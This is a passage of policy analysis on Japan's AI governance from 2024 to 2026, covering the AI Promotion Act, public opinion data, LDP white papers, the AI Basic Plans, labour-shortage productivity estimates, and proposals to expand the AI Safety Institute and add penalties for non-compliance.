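The opinion figures are harder to reconcile with the Act, since a government trying to win the public's trust could easily have used them to justify a stricter law. In a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. In the same survey, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, which was middling among the 17 countries but higher than in the United States (67%), Germany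 (65%) or China (56%).

The study group had more evidence supporting this from two other surveys. In one, of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI-related crime, the most popular request. In the other, people who were reluctant to use generative AI said what would change their minds. Their most common answers included ways to monitor and audit its use, ways to tell facts from falsehoods, and rules on privacy, at about 22% each.

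Supporters of the Act can reply that trust does not require new penalties. Minutes of a November 2025 government meeting, published by the Cabinet Office, record the view that the AI Basic Plan and the Article 13 guidelines were key to easing public anxiety and getting more people to use AI. Clearer guidance could help people who do not know which laws already apply. The KPMG survey was published before the ministries' combined business guidelines of April 2024, so it cannot show that those guidelines failed.

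This reply is only partly convincing, because the people surveyed were judging "current rules and laws", which the government now planned to rely on. To raise the 13% figure, officials would have to explain those laws better or enforce them more visibly. But people who want "regulation" do not necessarily support the Responsible AI bill. The request for stronger action against misuse and crime fits a crackdown on fraud and deepfakes better than a duty on developers to test their models.

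When the lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the AI bill, it passed a non-binding resolution, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). The committee called for strict enforcement against sexual deepfakes, especially those using images of children, and for research on making AI follow human values. It also asked the government to consider both the benefits of wider AI use and ways to minimise risk.

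### Digital Nippon 2025 and the party's part in the law

In 2025 the party's digital headquarters put forward a general programme, Digital Nippon 2025, rather than an AI white paper as prominent as the 2024 one. It presented the programme to the digital minister on 20 May, eight days before parliament passed the Act. The Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) lists data strategy, the use of AI and digital skills among the programme's themes, but mentions no separate AI white paper.

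The next known party document with that title is the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in April 2026. The party therefore probably included its 2025 AI proposals in the general programme instead of issuing a third white paper, though the Digital Agency's notice is too brief to rule out an AI chapter under the old name.

Masaaki Taira, the first chair of the AI project team, was the minister who received the programme. According to *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions* (Sakamaki, 2025), Taira had already linked the party's goal to the government's work at an official meeting in February. His move into the cabinet gave the goal an advocate inside the government while it was preparing the bill.

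Neither Shiozaki nor Hirai seems to have made a widely reported statement about the Act while officials were drafting it or parliament was debating it. Their support for wider AI use fits the Act's purpose, but it does not show whether they welcomed the loss of the binding duties or merely accepted it.

### The slogan in the AI Basic Plan

On 23 December 2025 the cabinet, now led by Sanae Takaichi, adopted the first AI Basic Plan. In the English version of the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the opening chapter is titled "Aiming to Become 'the most AI-friendly country in the world'".

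The Japanese wording changed, though the English translation doesn't show it. The Liberal Democratic Party had used the loanword "friendly" and defined it to include understanding of AI as well as ease. The government's phrase, in the plan published by the Cabinet Office, means "the country where it is easiest in the world to develop and use AI", which is almost the same wording the study group had used a year earlier. The government kept the part about ease and left out the part about understanding, although the plan still promises to teach people about AI.

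The plan also adopts the party's idea of a cycle in which wider use of AI leads to better Japanese products. It stresses AI for robots, factories and scientific research, where Japan has industrial experience and specialised data. This is a more specific answer to the dominance of American models than the party gave in 2024, but it depends on companies sharing data they may prefer to keep secret.

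Labour shortages are one of the plan's main reasons for moving quickly. The Cabinet Office wants AI to help with care work, transport, construction and local government. It promises to subsidise adoption by small firms, support retraining, and study whether AI replaces workers or complements them, a question the 2024 white paper had left open.

The government plans to set an example by giving ministry staff access to generative AI and reviewing regulations that hinder its use. The plan sets no target for adoption or investment that would show when Japan had become the most AI-friendly country. Under the plan, the AI Strategic Headquarters will choose "appropriate benchmarks", and the government will normally revise the plan every year.

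On safety, the plan relies on the Article 13 guidelines, investigations under Article 16 and a larger AISI. It commits the government to roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately, with Britain's equivalent, which has about 200 people, as the benchmark. Four days earlier, the LDP had urged the government to use the same benchmark in its *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). The plan must have been nearly finished by then, so the dates alone do not show that the idea came from the party.

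The party wanted developers around the world to ask AISI to test their frontier models before release. A larger staff would make such tests more credible, and foreign companies might value an independent assessment when selling to Japanese customers. But testing would still be voluntary, whereas the Responsible AI bill would have made it a legal duty.

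## AI agents, labour shortages and calls for stronger enforcement, 2026

On 15 January 2026 Shiozaki said that Japan was not trying to compete head-on with American foundation models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. He described a future in which Japanese models trained for specific uses would work alongside foreign general-purpose models under a regulatory framework. Kwaak (2026) reported the remarks in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, and called Shiozaki an architect of the LDP's AI policy.

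Shiozaki had made much the same point in 2023, when he said Japan would not build another battleship *Yamato*. By 2026 there were products that fit this view. Mitsubishi UFJ Bank, for example, was testing a system made with the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI that drafts loan-approval documents and runs financial simulations for lending to Japanese companies.

### A new goal, and who wrote it

That spring the LDP published *AI White Paper 2.0*, which is mostly about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal without an instruction at each step. The party expects these systems to spread through companies, hospitals and ministries, and wants Japan to redesign its institutions on the assumption that such systems are in use. It calls this redesign "AX", short for AI transformation, and describes the resulting "AI-driven nation" as "Japan's new national goal". The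 opening chapter presents "AI-friendly" as the slogan of the previous three years.

Little connects Shiozaki or Hirai with the drafting. The paper came from the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee, which Taira chaired. Its working group had seven members, including four lawyers, a former vice-minister for digital transformation and Naoto Ikegai, who had helped present the Responsible AI bill in 2024. The group finished in late April, and the Japanese text, 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May. Hirai probably had some say, because the subcommittee belonged to the digital headquarters, which he had led in 2024, and he was still the party's leading voice on digital policy that summer. Shiozaki's January remarks fit the paper closely, but the party may already have agreed on the point.

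### Sovereignty without a national model

The subcommittee argued that owning a Japanese general-purpose model would not make the country secure, because AI also depends on chips, computing, cloud services, data and electricity, and a foreign supplier could cut off any of them. It therefore preferred "AI sovereignty" to "sovereign AI". Japan would use the best foreign technology for most private and general purposes. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, it would ensure that it controlled its AI systems or could replace them. It would also strengthen its position in chip-making equipment and silicon wafers, so that other countries needed Japan too.

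Mizuho Bank's *みずほ産業調査 Vol. 80* (March 2026) put more weight on domestic capacity. It called for strategic public and private investment in sovereign AI, which it defined as a state developing and running the core elements of AI without depending on others. The LDP considers complete self-sufficiency unrealistic, and on cost it is probably right. But its own policy has a weakness, because specialised systems are often built on a general model, and Japan's strength in wafers gives it only slow and indirect influence over that model's supplier. The subcommittee acknowledged part of this when it wrote that Japan still had to work out how to secure the safety of the models underneath its applications.

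The party has more confidence in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, because Japan already makes industrial robots and precision parts. The government expects ¥10.5 trillion of public and private investment in it by 2040, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research, 大和総研 (2026). But when the Cabinet Office compared nine humanoid robots in briefing slides in July, none were Japanese; five were American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. The subcommittee also admitted that Japan was weak in foundation models for robots, and that the factory data needed to train them was scattered across companies that rarely share it.

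### The labour argument

Earlier white papers had treated the falling population as one reason to use AI, and in 2026 it became the main one. Japan is short of workers, its population is ageing and its infrastructure is wearing out, so the subcommittee concluded that automation would bring greater benefits in Japan than anywhere else.

This shows that Japan has a great need for automation, but not that it can benefit from it. A care home that can't find staff gains more from a machine that can lift and wash people than from software that writes its records. The subcommittee expected agentic AI to replace simple and repetitive white-collar work first, while many of the worst shortages are in care, transport and construction. The argument works only if robots improve quickly or office workers change jobs.

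The subcommittee took the possibility of job losses seriously, citing an OECD estimate that 27% of occupations are at risk of automation and research suggesting that inexperienced young workers would suffer most. It asked the government to study the effects on employment regularly, pay for retraining, give young people vocational training and improve job matching at Hello Work, the public employment service. It warned that AI transformation (AX) could not succeed across society without preparation for unemployment and unstable wages. The subcommittee discussed employment more fully than in 2023 or 2024, but its April session on work heard from an economist and the labour ministry and again did not hear from a trade union.

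The subcommittee proposed attracting people to essential jobs by publicising the jobs' appeal. That seems weak if people avoid them because of the pay. The draft of the government's revised AI Basic Plan goes a little further. The Cabinet Office wants to retrain people as "advanced essential workers", who would use digital tools to earn more than essential workers do now.

### Are 12 million workers' worth of time within reach?

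According to the July slides, robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together would cut working time by an average of 17.2%, which the Cabinet Office equates to about 12 million workers. That conversion is correct, since Japan has roughly 68 million people in work and 17.2% of that is 11.7 million. For someone on a 40-hour week, the cut would be just under seven hours.

The estimate comes from a January 2025 report by Mizuho Research & Technologies. The slides do not show when the saving would arrive or how quickly companies would have to adopt the technology. The slide with the estimate also lists a labour productivity gain of 1.3% a year. Doing the same work in 17.2% less time raises productivity by about 21%, which would take between 14 and 15 years at that rate. If the saving and the productivity gain belong to the same forecast, the 12 million figure is for about 2040.

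In June 2026 the government's economic councils heard a separate, more modest official forecast that faster adoption of AI would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. This is a narrower measure than labour productivity, so the forecasts can both be true, but the more modest one is a reason not to treat 17.2% as settled.

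Saved labour also has to move to the jobs that are short of staff. The Cabinet Office compares the 12 million with the loss of about 15 million working-age people outside Tokyo over 30 years, and assumes that freed labour will shift to occupations that still have shortages. But if an accountant in Osaka saves seven hours a week, the firm might take on more clients or cut overtime, which would be welcome but would not fill a bus driver's vacancy in Akita.

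Saving a national average of 17.2% of working time would also require very wide use of these technologies. If half of all workers used them, each would have to save about 34%. In *人工知能・ロボットと生産性・労働市場*, Morikawa (2025) reports a survey which found that only 11.7% of workers used AI in their jobs in November 2024. Use has grown since then, but official comparisons still show Japanese companies well behind.

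| Measure | Japan | United States | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using generative AI at work, 2023 | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| Companies using generative AI at work, 2024 | 55.2% | 90.6% | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| Individuals who have ever used generative AI, 2024 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 59.2% |
| Microsoft's estimate of the population using AI, early 2026 | 22.5% | 31.3% | 16.4% | not given |

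The first three rows come from surveys by Japan's communications ministry. Between 2023 and 2024 Japanese companies gained slightly on American ones but fell further behind German ones. Microsoft's newer estimate is more encouraging. It ranks Japan 48th in the world, but ahead of China and with the third-fastest growth. The two figures for China differ enormously because the methods differ, so it would be rash to claim that Japan has overtaken China.

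AI use is lowest among some of the businesses where it is most expected to ease labour shortages. Only 8.9% of health, care and welfare providers and 12.4% of logistics and transport businesses had adopted generative AI, according to *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), a 日本時事新聞 report on a government expert panel that met in October. The LDP puts the rate among firms with fewer than 100 employees below 10%. It blames managers who do not understand AI, a lack of specialists, and subsidies that are hard to use for AI projects.

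Among people in Japan who did not use generative AI in 2024, about 40% said they did not need it and 39% said they did not know how to use it. Neither reason has much to do with how strict the law is, so training and useful products would probably do more for adoption than looser or tighter rules.

### Penalties for refusing to answer

The party moved back towards its 2024 position on regulation. The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, "including penalties", against bad-faith operators that do not comply with requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Companies could so far ignore these requests without punishment. In the meantime, the subcommittee said, officials should make fuller use of their existing powers.

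The main reason was concern that Japan might know less than the United States, Europe or China in an emergency. The Responsible AI bill had been drafted with the same concern in mind. The subcommittee also revived part of that bill by asking the government to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. It called the bill the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, which overstates the bill's influence, since little of it survived.

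The proposed reporting would cover a different set of companies. The test in 2024 was mainly the scale and purpose of a foundation model, but in 2026 it was the AI's importance to society. The 2026 test could include a fairly small model that runs a payment network and might exclude a much more capable one with few important users in Japan. In its discussion of cyberattacks, the party worried most about the second kind.

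The subcommittee also rejected the government study group's wait-and-see approach to new laws. It thought AI was changing too quickly to wait for a disaster, and that parliament should keep updating binding law in advance.

Its reasons included deepfakes, copyright infringement and, most recently, cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with AI carrying out 80–90% of the operation. In April 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release, could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software by itself. Japanese banks and power companies might run some of that software, so the Japanese government had a direct interest in knowing what the model could do.

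The proposed penalty would only help the government get information from developers. A developer that answered every question honestly would not be fined, however dangerous its model. As with the Responsible AI bill, a fine would matter most to companies with a presence in Japan, such as Anthropic, which opened a Tokyo office in October 2025.

### What rights holders and companies could object to

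Copyright holders objected to a foreign company's video generator that had produced clips resembling famous Japanese works. Requests from the government and the LDP had brought only some improvement. In February TikTok briefed the subcommittee on Seedance 2.0, a video generator from its parent company. Publishing and voice-rights groups appeared before it in April, whereas artists' organisations had not appeared for the 2024 paper.

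The subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office to press operators of AI services that often produce infringing material for an explanation, including what training data they had used. It also wanted model contracts for licensing and further discussion of a law to protect performers' voices. It did not propose requiring developers to get permission before training on a work. Under this plan, an illustrator whose drawings are already in a training set would learn more, but would still be paid only through a voluntary licence or a lawsuit. The party noted that Japanese rights holders have rarely sued.

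The study group's earlier concern that penalties would scare off careful firms still applies. Limiting penalties to "bad-faith" operators partly addresses it, but the subcommittee did not define bad faith, and a company might have a legitimate reason to withhold a trade secret or a customer's data. A law would worry businesses much less if it specified which requests were compulsory, how long companies had to reply and how officials would protect secrets.

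### A larger AISI

The government needs people who understand a developer's answers to use them well. In December 2025 the subcommittee asked it to expand AISI from 30 staff to 60, take secondments from every ministry and pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, like Britain's institute. The Cabinet Office briefing *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* gives both targets. Reaching 200 would mean growing more than sixfold, so recruiting staff could easily be harder than funding them.

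AISI has tested how well models could develop attack code and judged the ability of openly downloadable models to be limited. One of them, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80 points out of 16, against 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. AISI signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but hiring more staff would not by itself give it a right of access to future models that developers withhold, as happened with Mythos.

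Takaichi seems to have recognised this. On 10 July she said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that it could evaluate high-performance AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *人工知能戦略本部*). She did not mention penalties or say whether developers would have to submit their models.

### The revised plan and the autumn of 2026

The cabinet adopted the second AI Basic Plan on 14 July. The draft that ministers approved four days earlier keeps the goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It adds AX, "AI sovereignty" and a focus on specialised and physical AI, all of which are also in the LDP's white paper. The white paper may have influenced the plan, but the two were developed at the same time. Cabinet Office papers show that Takaichi had ordered a revision in December 2025 and that government working groups were meeting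 by February.

The government was more cautious about enforcement than the party. The draft plan includes quicker use of Article 16 and continuous review of the AI Promotion Act, but its governance chapter has no penalties.

Hirai's main public document that year was Digital Nippon 2026, the party's general digital programme, subtitled "Responsible Agile Governance". He was due to explain it at the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan on 2 July. The club's invitation, *Japan's AI Future* (2026), describes a plan for one-stop government services, faster digitisation of local government and AI throughout public administration. The club linked the programme to a warning by the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, that Japan could become an "AI colony". Neither the club's description nor Matsumoto's warning is evidence of Hirai's own position on penalties.

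Hirai's concerns were clearer in October, when the LDP opened a new headquarters for AI and the digital society with him in charge. Its first meeting, on 13 October, was about cyberattacks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was the guest. According to the party's account, Hirai said that recent attacks had very probably used AI, and that people who had grown used to AI sensed its dangers differently from those who had not. Other lawmakers asked for closer ties between Anthropic, AISI and the government's cybersecurity office. The party announced no new proposal. Shiozaki's January remarks remain his last widely reported statement of the year on AI policy.

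Taira, who by then led the party's cybersecurity headquarters, sounded more relaxed about access to American developers. In the headline of Toyo Keizai's November interview, *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く* (2026), he says the government could now work closely with them if something happened. If he is right, the danger of being left uninformed has shrunk since the spring, but the arrangement still depends on the goodwill of companies that also answer to the US government.

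On 1 October, Communist Party members of parliament asked the government to press the United States, China and others to halt or ban the most advanced AI development, the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), reported in *最先端ＡＩ開発停止・禁止 米中など開発国に要求を*. The LDP's white paper asks the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain one that threatens society, but it does not suggest stopping their development.

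The government began reviewing the law that month. On 22 October a new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, listed its subjects, which included changes to the AI Promotion Act, contracts made by AI agents and the work that only licensed professionals may do. Four days later the government's expert panel discussed a working group on revising the Act and on indicators of progress. Kihara promised an interim summary by the end of the year, but the government planned to work out its measures for stronger AI governance only after the New Year, 日本時事新聞 reported.
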